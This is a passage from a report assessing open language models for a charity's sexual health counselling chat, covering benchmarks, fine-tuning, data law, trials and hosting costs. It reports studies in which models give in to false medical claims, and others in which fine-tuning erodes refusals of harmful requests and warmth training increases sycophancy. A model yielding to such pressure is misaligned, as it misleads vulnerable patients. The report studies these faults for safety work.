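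The psychologists' comments apply to both kinds of model. One objected that a model had offered four options to a patient with low energy and severe depression, who was unlikely to manage that many. Another thought most of the conversations encouraged dependency, because the model produced all the solutions without first asking the patient for ideas. The models wrote more than ten sentences a turn on average. Telling them to stay under four raised the average score but lowered the best score. The charity's replies average 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so it could try the same limit on its present model.

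The simulated patients were easier than real ones. The psychologists found that these patients opened up quickly and accepted suggestions, so the test included little resistance. The researchers had also planned to score how models handled a crisis, but dropped this because the models either replied safely or refused, which left no useful variation to score. The evidence therefore covers crises in conversations of up to 20 turns and longer conversations without a crisis, but not a patient who first mentions suicide near the end of a long conversation.

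### When a patient insists on something false

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In the charity's chat, a model might correctly advise a patient that she may need emergency contraception, then withdraw the advice when she replies that her friend never got pregnant that way.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured this with 500 medical questions and a plausible false claim about each, which a doctor had checked. In some trials the claim came with the question, and in others the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly. The researchers ran 1.2 million trials on five open models. These are the percentages of trials in which each model gave in:

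| Model | False claim comes with the question | User disputes a correct answer | Same, when the user is a layperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.15 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.37 | 8.64 | 7.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.84 | 9.45 | 7.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 4.50 | 14.12 | 9.78 |
| All five | 2.53 | 6.99 | 5.05 |

The choice of open model matters, because the best gave in to a layperson's challenge about once in 300 trials and the worst about once in 10. This skill is separate from counselling, since gpt-oss-120b, which gave in least often, was among the weakest in the therapy simulation.

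Supplying the verified answer in the instructions, as a service does when it retrieves clinical guidance, cut the rate at which models gave in from 3.73% to 1.34% when the claim came with the question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user disputed an answer. In those disputes, models gave in more often to users who offered no source, as most patients who disagree with a chatbot will, than to users who cited made-up guidelines (8.69% against 5.67%).

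The study tested no proprietary models, so it does not measure the gap between them and open models. Earlier studies found that proprietary models also give in to false claims, but one that used the same collection of questions found they did so more often when the false claim came first, the reverse of the pattern here. gpt-oss-120b also judged its own replies, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of a doctor and a researcher on a sample of 480. The false claims were about medical facts, so it remains unknown how easily these models would agree with a depressed patient who says her family would be better off without her.

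### Languages other than English

The evidence on other languages concerns health information rather than counselling. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages, grouping the languages by how much training text exists for each.

In one task, researchers asked models a medical question, then asked it again after mentioning a risk factor and ruling it out, and measured how similar the two replies were. In English and seven other well-resourced languages, GPT-4o mini scored 0.781 and the best open model 0.753. In Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, the scores were 0.743 and 0.681, so the gap roughly doubled.

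Open models also differed in how often they responded that they did not know an answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 91% of cases in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali and in 84% in the four least-resourced languages. For Microsoft's small Phi-4 mini, the rate fell from 91% to 25% between the same two groups. A Somali-speaking patient would be more likely to get a confidently invented answer from Phi-4 mini, and an English-speaking tester at the charity would not see the problem.

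The 15 languages do not include Polish or Urdu, which are spoken by some of the charity's users. A service with many patients who speak a language outside the 15 should have a fluent clinician compare the candidate models, since English scores are a poor guide to performance in other languages.

### Size, reasoning and the models a service could run

Larger open models do not always score higher in counselling and crisis tests. Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights beat the 27-billion version in the therapy simulation. In the crisis test, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, scored 90.86, almost the same as Qwen3-32B with 32 billion. Size matters more among the smallest models. Qwen3-8B scored about six points below Qwen3-32B, and Granite 4.0 H Micro reached only 70 even with the better instructions.

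Longer reasoning before a reply did not help on average. Vowels and colleagues compared 30 matched pairs of settings, and more reasoning lowered the risk score in 21 of them, with an average loss of 0.6 points. Qwen3-235B scored lower as a therapist in its reasoning version (2.82) than in its ordinary version (3.48). The charity can start with reasoning switched off and turn it on only if its own tests show a benefit.

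Newer models do not reliably counsel better than older ones. In the test by Flathers and colleagues, Kimi K3 scored 0.059 below Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

Proprietary models also fall short of what clinicians expect. None of the twelve models in the therapy simulation averaged 4 out of 6, and Pombal and colleagues concluded that even the most advanced were probably unsuitable for mental health use. Vowels and colleagues are more optimistic about newer models, and think the leading ones could give low-risk emotional support and gather information, provided that a person takes over when the model finds a risk. The charity would need a person to take over in those cases whether it used an open or a proprietary model.

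The recent tests by Vowels and colleagues and by Flathers and colleagues left out some open models that a health service might consider, including gpt-oss and Google's medical model, MedGemma. Medical training does not guarantee better results. The three specialised medical models in the multilingual study admitted uncertainty in only 40% to 42% of cases in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, well below most of the general models. The gap between open and proprietary models also varies by subject. In cancer care, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly outscored the open GLM-5.1 (0.372 to 0.325), but at more than five times the cost.

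If the charity still uses GPT-4o mini, which it must replace by January anyway, it could switch to one of several open models that scored higher in the crisis test, including Qwen3-32B, which scored 5.5 points higher. If it uses GPT-5.6 Luna, switching to Qwen3-32B would mean a score about three points lower, or six points lower on exploration. Kimi K2.5 would match Luna, but it has about a trillion weights, so the charity would almost certainly have to rent it from a hosting company, which would be another data processor. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on counselling examples might narrow the gap with Luna, but the charity would have to confirm that with its own test conversations. None of the studies reports how a model handles a message like the one the charity's patient sent, which combines a question about missed pills with a wish to be dead.

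## Adapting an open model to counselling

Researchers have mostly compared proprietary models with general open models that had little or no preparation for counselling. The charity can adapt such a model to its own chat by writing better instructions, supplying approved text for it to draw on, or training it further on examples. Further training costs the most and is the only one of these methods that changes the model's weights.

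### Instructions and approved text

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* describes adapting an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, without further training. The researchers ran it on their own computer to draft replies to patients taking an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They gave the model instructions, a summary of the treatment manual, basic facts about the patient, and the patient's message. They used a summary because the full manual was longer than the model could process at once.

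Retrieval avoids that limit by adding to the prompt only the passages that match the patient's message. However, the search may return the wrong rule for the patient who missed two pills unless the model first asks which pill she takes. Her message also mentions wishing she were dead, and a search might return text on only one of the two subjects, so crisis guidance belongs in the instructions sent with every request.

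*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 mental health chatbots. One of them, TeaBot, declines to answer when it has low confidence that its material matches the user's message. HopeBot, which relied on instructions to GPT-3.5, responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct users to emergency care.

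Retrieval supplies facts but does little to improve how a model conducts a conversation. *TherapyGym* (2026) includes a sample conversation in which a model without special training comforts an angry patient at every turn but never sets an agenda or uses a CBT technique. After training, the model did both. The mental health company SonderMind (2026) justifies training its own model by arguing that instructions do not change what a model "reaches for by default". SonderMind is promoting its own product, but the charity could test the claim by checking whether better instructions fix a fault before paying for training.

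### How fine-tuning works

Each training example pairs a conversation so far with the reply a good counsellor would give. The training software has the model predict that reply one token at a time. Where the model gave the correct token a low probability, the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After thousands of adjustments, the model tends to reply like the examples, even to messages that were not in them.

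Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing power, so most small teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

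*W* + *s* × *BA*

where *s* is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. *A* and *B* together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*. The 8 is the rank, and a higher rank allows a more complex change. A variant called QLoRA also stores *W* at lower precision to save memory.

The trained matrices are stored in a small separate file called an adapter. The charity could switch it off to get the original model back. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so the charity would have to train again if it moved to a newer open model.

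### What the training data looks like

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe training sets of very different sizes:

| Chatbot | Base model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| VCounselor | ChatGLM2-6B | 80 annotated counselling cases |
| TeaBot | GPT-3 | 240 examples of distorted thinking, which a psychologist checked |
| DrBot | DialoGPT | 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts |
| Psy-LLM | PanGu and WenZhong | Chinese web text and 56,000 question-and-answer pairs |
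| Therabot | Falcon-7B and Llama 2 70B | CBT dialogues that experts curated |

The content of training examples can matter more than their number. The team behind Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, first trained a model on posts from internet forums. Its lead developer, Nick Jacobson, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that this model responded to users' depression by saying it was depressed too. The team then tried transcripts of real therapy sessions, but the resulting model produced murmurs of encouragement and blamed people's problems on their mothers. The researchers eventually created their own dialogues. Jacobson told Stephanie Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that more than 100 people had spent 100,000 hours on Therabot over six years.

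### Where counselling transcripts can lawfully come from

Dialogues written by the charity's counsellors raise the fewest legal problems, because they contain no patient data. If a 12-turn dialogue took 90 minutes to write, 500 would take 750 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. The counsellors could include situations that public data lacks, such as someone who asks about missed pills and also says they wish they were dead.

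The charity's past conversations would be more realistic training data, but patients wrote them to get help. Training a model is a new purpose, so under the GDPR the charity would need to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one or ask for consent. It would also need an Article 9 exception for health data, and it owes patients a duty of confidentiality. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous text, but that standard is hard to meet. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, told Valley News (2026) that removing names is not enough, because the rest of a conversation can identify someone. His team has never trained a model on its study participants' chats, which would require consent from all of them.

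The charity could ask patients for optional consent to train on a conversation after it ends, though not after a crisis conversation. If a patient later withdrew consent, the charity would have to remove her words from the training set and might have to retrain the model, since the charity can't simply delete one conversation from the weights.

A service can lose its users' trust by sharing their data, even when the small print permits it. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text, had shared anonymised conversations with a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. Users had accepted terms that allowed data sharing, but after public criticism the charity ended the arrangement within days.

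Public counselling datasets are free to download, but their licences may allow only research, and some contain forum posts whose authors never agreed to this use. The charity could also have a model write training examples. It would probably use an open model, after checking its licence, because contracts with hosted providers may bar training on their models' replies.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is the best-tested case of an open model that clinicians trained for therapy. Heinz told Valley News that the team had trained its own model from scratch, but Jacobson told Hepburn that the trial version used the open models Falcon and Llama 2. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the team fine-tuned them with QLoRA. Heinz may therefore have meant that the team created the training dialogues from scratch, not the models.

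*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports a study of 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to the Therabot app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

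The team published these average changes in symptom scores in NEJM AI in March 2025. A larger fall means a greater improvement.

| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Generalised anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

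The three conditions are measured on different scales, so the rows are not comparable. All differences between the groups were statistically significant. Participants who used Therabot sent it 260 messages on average over about six hours, and they rated their relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions among Therabot's users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns. These percentages don't subtract the improvement among people on the waiting list, whose depression scores fell by more than half as much as those of Therabot's users over eight weeks.

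Many people join a trial when they feel at their worst, and some would recover without treatment. A waiting-list group shows how much people improve anyway. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap between the groups is good evidence that access to Therabot helped, but it doesn't show which part of the program helped. Daily prompts, the expectation of improvement or contact with the research team could account for some of the gap. An ordinary chatbot or a self-help book might have done as well, so the trial provides no evidence that fine-tuning made the difference. Waiting lists can also exaggerate a benefit if people who have been promised treatment put off seeking other help.

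Heinz and colleagues call for a trial against an active alternative and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the first kind, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only. With about 60 people in each group, such a trial can reliably detect only moderate or large differences.

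### How staff supervised Therabot

Accounts of the supervision differ. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team monitored every message "in near real time". His account fits the published results better, because staff had to correct Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts.

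Therabot's users sent about 26,000 messages in all, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. At that rate, about 120 of the charity's 240,000 replies a month would need correcting. The true number could be higher because, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. At 30 seconds a reply, checking all 240,000 would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 13 full-time staff. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed professional to check any mental health advice that AI writes before the patient sees it, according to Valley News.

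Software handled part of the crisis work in the trial. Separate models classified each message by level of risk, from thoughts of death without intent to a plan for the near future. When the risk was serious, the software displayed a flashing red button with emergency numbers in the app and paged the research team. Therabot continued the conversation. Jacobson reasoned that some people will accept help only from the chatbot, so withholding it could leave them worse off. The charity could copy this arrangement with any model, but it could not adopt Therabot itself, which in August 2026 was available only in Dartmouth's studies.

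### Jacaranda Health's Swahili model

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, trained an open model for a service much larger than the charity's. Its PROMPTS service texts advice to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. According to IDRC, a Canadian research funder, the help desk was soon receiving more than 1,000 messages a day. In 2019 Jacaranda introduced software that sorted messages by urgency and sent pre-written replies. AI4D, a programme that supports AI projects in Africa, puts the volume at more than 5,000 messages a day.

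Jacaranda Health built its own model, UlizaLlama, mainly because of language. Its *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* argues that ready-made models work poorly in languages with little training text and without adaptation to a subject such as health. Mothers also mix Swahili and English in one message. Privacy was another reason, so Jacaranda Health designed UlizaLlama for organisations to run on their own servers and keep control of sensitive data.

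The team released a Swahili model in October 2023 and a version covering Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu in 2024. To build the later version, the team trained Llama 3 on ordinary text in each language, merged the results and then fine-tuned the model. An English-language charity could skip the language training, but might need it if some patients write in Urdu.

According to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, a customised open model called UlizaMama now answers mothers in English and Swahili, and nurses take over when it identifies a risk. Most mothers get a quick answer this way, and the charity plans a similar arrangement.

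The published evidence on quality is thin. In its 2024 announcement, Jacaranda called its results promising but gave no figures. Its technology director told the news site Context that it was aiming for about 85% accuracy. If that meant 15 replies in 100 were wrong, a model answering 5,000 messages a day would get 750 wrong. AI4D credits PROMPTS with a 20% rise in attendance at prenatal checkups, but that figure covers the whole service, including its reminders.

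In Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*, a Jacaranda manager puts the total cost at about a dollar per user until a year after birth. This figure does not show whether UlizaMama is cheaper than a hosted model, or how much of the development cost was paid from grants such as the $1.4 million from Google's charitable arm.

Jacaranda does not appear to have published a list of tasks it left to a hosted model. It has planned a telephone service for mothers who cannot easily read, using OpenAI technology. The technology included Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose weights are public, so Jacaranda could run that part itself. UlizaMama would still write the answers.

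The charity could copy how HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, tested its models. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) compares two of them with Llama 3.1 8B, the model they came from. HelpMum trained its two models on public health guidance and anonymised chat logs, and Nigerian doctors rated the replies without knowing which model had written them. The blinding matters because six people affiliated with HelpMum worked on the study.

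### A narrow task where an open model caught up

The strongest result for fine-tuning comes from radiology. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open Gemma 3 12B to identify which of four kinds of bleeding a brain scan report described. They used LoRA to train it on 2,000 real reports that GPT-4o had labelled, with identifying details removed. They then tested the models on 100 other reports that radiologists had labelled, scoring them from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing labels or adding wrong ones.

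| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.850 |
| Gemma, trained on real reports | 0.845 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.667 |
| Gemma, trained on reports that GPT-4o invented | 0.645 |

Training took under two hours, and the whole process cost about $6, mostly for GPT-4o's labels. The test was small, with reports from a single hospital, and only 11 described the two rarest kinds of bleeding. Both models scored below 0.5 on old bleeds, which they confused with other changes in the brain, a weakness Gemma learned from GPT-4o.

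The charity similarly needs to sort incoming messages into categories such as no risk, a passive wish to be dead, a plan to die, or abuse. A small open model on the charity's own server could do this if counsellors labelled the training examples, and it would keep working when the main provider failed. The poor result with invented reports suggests training the model on real messages, if the charity can lawfully use them, or at least on messages written by people.

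The result does not carry over to writing counselling replies, because a distressed message has many good answers and each reply affects what the patient says next. With scan reports, training has a clear target and researchers can count the errors, because a report either mentions an old bleed or does not.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, came closer to the charity's task. They adapted three open models of about 8 billion weights to answer patients' messages to an American hospital, then scored each draft on how much of it matched what a clinician wrote, with 1 meaning a complete match.

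| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Short instructions | 0.10 |
| Retrieval, with five examples in the prompt | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning on 144,000 real exchanges | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning reduced the surplus text in the drafts, but it also reduced how much of the clinician's reply they covered, from 26% to 16%. Clinicians answer the same message differently, so a low score does not prove that a draft was bad. Still, fine-tuning on 144,000 real exchanges gave almost no improvement over putting five examples in the prompt, which is a good reason for the charity to try examples first. The models were weakest at asking patients for more information, the same skill that separated strong from weak models in simulated crises.

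### How training can weaken safety behaviour

Fine-tuning was the most common technical safety measure in the 21 chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, but it can also make a model less safe. Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people at risk, and fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new examples are harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 0.3% to about 16%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, it rose from 5.5% to about 32%. Using a hosted model therefore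 does not avoid this problem if the customer fine-tunes it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested a change closer to counselling in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, training five models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. The warmer models made errors more often, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, including in medical advice. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Counselling examples are warm by design, and many of the charity's patients are sad. Neither experiment used dialogues that clinicians had written, so the size of the effect in a counselling model is uncertain.

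One remedy is to mix safety examples into the training data. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made Llama models much safer. Models trained on too many refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous. That would be a serious fault in the charity's chat, where someone may ask whether it is safe to take GHB before sex. The charity's examples should therefore show a counsellor answering such questions and asking about risk. Therabot's training data included dialogues with people in crisis for this purpose.

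Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed safer when developers left the safety instructions out during fine-tuning and added them only when the model went into use. With LoRA, the charity can also reduce the scaling factor *s* after training to weaken the effect of the training examples. It should also keep its crisis classifier and its checks on replies as separate programs, so that fine-tuning the counselling model cannot change them.

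The charity can check for damage from training by sending the same crisis messages to the model with the adapter on and off, and having counsellors compare the replies without knowing which is which. If the replies are worse with the adapter on, the training is the likely cause. The charity should repeat this comparison after every training run, because each new adapter in effect creates a new model version that its clinicians have not approved.

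## Running an open model: hardware, cost, security and licences

An open model such as Qwen3-32B is free to download, but to use it in the chat, the charity would need a computer that can run it at all hours, people to look after that computer, and a licence that allows counselling.

### Memory and load

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantisation, halves or quarters the total. At 4 bits (half a byte), a model with 120 billion weights takes 60 GB.

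| Model | Weights (billions) | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1,000 | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The GPU also needs working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation. For each token, Qwen3-32B normally stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each of its 64 layers, or 262 kilobytes in total. The charity's twelfth turn has 4,420 input tokens and 200 output tokens, so it needs about 1.2 GB. The model at 8 bits per weight and ten such conversations at once would need about 44 GB, which fits easily on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB.

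Rounding a model's weights can make it less accurate. The loss is usually small at 8 bits and harder to predict at 4. A published counselling score may have been measured at a different precision from the one the charity would use.

The charity's load is light for such a machine. Over a month it averages 277 input tokens and 18.5 output tokens a second, or one request every 11 seconds. If each reply takes ten seconds, the server would be writing about one at a time, and perhaps five on a busy evening. A data-centre GPU that handles many requests together can usually produce hundreds of tokens a second from a model of this size. The charity would still need a second server, because any machine sometimes fails or has to restart for security updates. It would therefore pay for two machines that were idle most of the time.

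### Places to run it

A hospital may have room for a server in its own data centre, but the charity would more likely rent one with a GPU from a cloud company in London, under a data processor contract. The company would supply the hardware, electricity and network, and the charity would install and maintain the software.

Microsoft, Amazon and others run popular open models in their cloud catalogues and charge by the token, so the charity would have less of the work to do and would pay nothing for idle machines. But the cloud company decides how long to offer each model. In the schedule Microsoft published in June, DeepSeek-R1 was due to leave the Azure catalogue on 13 August 2026, and Kimi K2.5, the highest-scoring open model in the crisis test, on 26 January 2027. Another copy of Kimi K2.5, which the hosting company Fireworks runs for Azure customers, was due to leave on 1 July 2026. The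 schedule gave no date for gpt-oss-120b.

These dates matter less than the end of GPT-4o, because the charity can run the same weights with another company or on a rented server. It would still have to check the replies after the move, since the new host may round the weights differently or apply other filters.

A small model can also run on the patient's phone, so that her words never leave it. A model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits takes 1.5 to 2 GB of memory, and many phones have 6 to 12 GB. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues built such an app for psychiatric assessment (*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, 2026), using three fine-tuned models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. They report that its diagnoses were about as accurate as those of their earlier server version. This result is for diagnosis, which is a different task from counselling.

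Phones run such models at only about 5 to 15 tokens a second, so an average reply from the charity's chat would take 13 to 40 seconds. The smallest models also gave the weakest counselling in published tests. The charity would not know about a crisis unless the app sent it data, and an abusive partner might find the conversation on the phone. Counsellors' own computers are a better place for a small model, which could draft replies for counsellors to correct, though a few laptops could not handle 670 conversations a day.

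The last option keeps a hosted model and puts a filter in front of it. Montagna, Ferretti and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving LLM-based chatbots for hypertensive patient self-management*, tested this for an Italian chatbot that helps people track their blood pressure. A small classifier on the team's own server sorted the messages. The server handled those containing personal data and sent the rest to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

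The classifier was right 96% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of six open models on the same sorting task. But it wrongly sent out one of 83 messages in which patients entered data and one of 19 about how they felt. Because there were only 19 messages about how patients felt, the true error rate for that kind could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. Montagna and colleagues considered any such leak unacceptable and ruled out the design for this use.

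Running open models locally avoided the leaks, and in blind ratings doctors liked two of the models' replies about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Those models date from 2023, so the scores are of historical interest. The live chatbot's response times are a more useful warning. Over 150 replies, it took 51 seconds on average and more than ten minutes at worst, though the team suspected network faults in the slowest cases.

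The filter suits the charity even less. Most of its patients' messages concern health or sex, so holding back everything sensitive would leave almost nothing for the hosted model to answer. Removing only names, phone numbers and addresses would reduce the harm from a leak, but it would not make the messages anonymous, so the charity would still need its contract with the provider.

### What it costs

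With a hosted model, the charity's monthly bill in dollars is

717.6 × *input price* + 48 × *output price*

with both prices per million tokens. With two rented servers it is

2 × 730 × *hourly rent* + *staff*

because a month has about 730 hours and the servers run through all of them. Rents vary several-fold between companies, so the table assumes $3 an hour for a server with one 80 GB GPU. It also assumes an engineer who costs $8,000 a month and spends one day a week on the servers. The price for gpt-oss-120b is roughly what cloud companies charged when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

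| Arrangement | Sum | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, hosted | At OpenAI's November 2026 prices | $96 |
| gpt-oss-120b from a cloud catalogue | 717.6 × $0.15 + 48 × $0.60 | $136 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, hosted | 717.6 × $2 + 48 × $10 | $1,915 |
| Two rented servers, without staff | 2 × 730 × $3 | $4,380 |
| Two rented servers, with staff | $4,380 + $1,600 | $5,980 |

At this volume the rented servers cost about three times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and about sixty times as much as GPT-6 Luna. At half the assumed rent the total would still be $3,790. The charity would have to handle about 62,000 conversations a month before the rented servers matched the price of Sol. It would need 1.25 million to match Luna, but that volume would probably require more than two servers, so they might never be as cheap as Luna.

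The gap is wider for a larger model. Kimi K2.5 quantised to 4 bits needs at least seven 80 GB GPUs, and in practice eight. Two eight-GPU servers would cost about $35,000 a month at the same rent per GPU.

Buying hardware can be cheaper. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits fits on one high-end gaming card, and two computers with such cards might cost $10,000, or about $280 a month over three years. But Nvidia's software licence bars most use of its gaming cards in data centres, so the computers would have to be in the charity's office, where a power cut or broadband failure would stop the chat. Staff time would then be most of the cost, and none of these sums includes anyone on call at night.

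Saving money is therefore a poor reason for an organisation of the charity's size to run its own servers. A large hospital can spread the cost over thousands of users and may already employ the engineers needed.

### University Hospital Bonn's isolated system

The German hospital whose researchers tested models on invented radiology requests also runs an open model. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. The system is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees, who can enter patient data without removing names.

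It runs on a single server with eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in all. For the pilot, the team used DeepSeek-R1, which needs 671 GB at 8 bits, so they had to round the weights to fewer than 8 bits.

The design is meant to stop any text from getting out, even if an attacker already controls one of the programs on the server. Only computers on the hospital's internal network can connect to the server. The chat page and vLLM, the software that runs the model, are on a separate network with no route to the internet. The server's firewall blocks outgoing connections, except those the chat page makes to a fixed address to check logins against the hospital's staff directory.

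The team wrote automated tests for these barriers, and the hospital can repeat them after every update. The tests try to reach public websites from inside the system and check the firewall rules and the encryption. If a forbidden connection becomes possible, the system shuts its programs down. The system passed every test, and monitoring found no outside connections during the pilot.

Approval took as much planning as the engineering. The hospital's board funded the project, and the data protection officer required a written assessment and a 30-day limit on stored chats, which is as long as OpenAI keeps its abuse logs by default. The information security officer carried out a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that nobody collected statistics to monitor staff. To comply with the EU's AI Act, the hospital requires employees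 to complete a training course before they can log in.

Twenty-two radiologists used the system for a week in July 2025, with ten prepared tasks. They rated its stability at 10 out of 10, its ease of use at 9 and its speed at 7. Half the replies began within about three seconds, and the model then produced about 25 tokens a second. The team attributes the limited speed to the server's age, because its GPUs exchange data slowly and a model this large has to be split across all of them. The team also notes that newer models such as gpt-oss-120b often fit on one GPU.

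After the week, the radiologists reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could have harmed a patient if nobody had corrected them. Those who used the model to translate, simplify or correct the language of a text reported none. Of the 16 who asked it to draft the conclusion of a scan report, three reported critical errors, and two of those saw several. The model did best when the text it received already contained the right answer. Counselling gives it much less information to work from, so the charity should expect more errors like those in the drafted conclusions.

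The pilot supports the security design better than it supports using the system for the charity's chat. It lasted a week, the radiologists reported the errors themselves, and the system never handled more than two requests at once. Its busiest hour had 40 requests, while the charity averages about 330 an hour. The charity's patients also connect from the public internet, so its chat page could not be cut off from the internet as Bonn's was. The charity could still isolate the model on a separate server that accepts requests only from the chat server and cannot open connections of its own. It could also build on the software and tests the Bonn team has published, which include setups for smaller models on a single consumer-grade GPU.

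### Work that passes to the charity

A provider does a lot of work that its customers never see. If the charity ran the model itself, it would need someone to do that work.

| Job | What the charity would have to do |
|---|---|
| Security updates | Update the operating system, the GPU drivers and the software that runs the model, then repeat the isolation tests |
| Filters | Run its own checks on messages and replies, with thresholds that let patients talk about sex and self-harm |
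| Crisis detection | Run a classifier on its own server and page a counsellor when it finds a patient at risk |
| Logs | Decide what the server may write to disk, who can read it and when to delete it |
| Night cover | Keep an engineer on call for the roughly 570 hours a month outside office hours |

Running an open model would let the charity control the filters, which is useful because Microsoft's default settings would probably have blocked the message from the patient who wished she were dead. The charity could adapt an open safety classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard. But nobody outside the charity would notice if that classifier failed at night.

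Depending on its version and settings, the software that runs a model may write whole prompts into its log files, so the server could keep conversations that the charity thought it had deleted. Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy threats to language models in healthcare, list patient text in debugging logs among the common weaknesses, along with badly configured access controls. They regard insiders as the most important threat when an organisation prepares patient data, because engineers and administrators handle the raw text every day.

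Health organisations that run their own systems sometimes get breached. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme sets a 14-day limit for installing serious security fixes, which would be a sensible minimum standard for the charity.

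The case closest to the charity's is that of Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy clinics. It left its patient database open to the internet without a proper password, and a hacker copied the therapy notes of about 33,000 people. In 2020 the hacker demanded money from the company, then from the patients. The company went bankrupt. Human therapists wrote those notes, but a self-hosted chat would collect the same kind of material.

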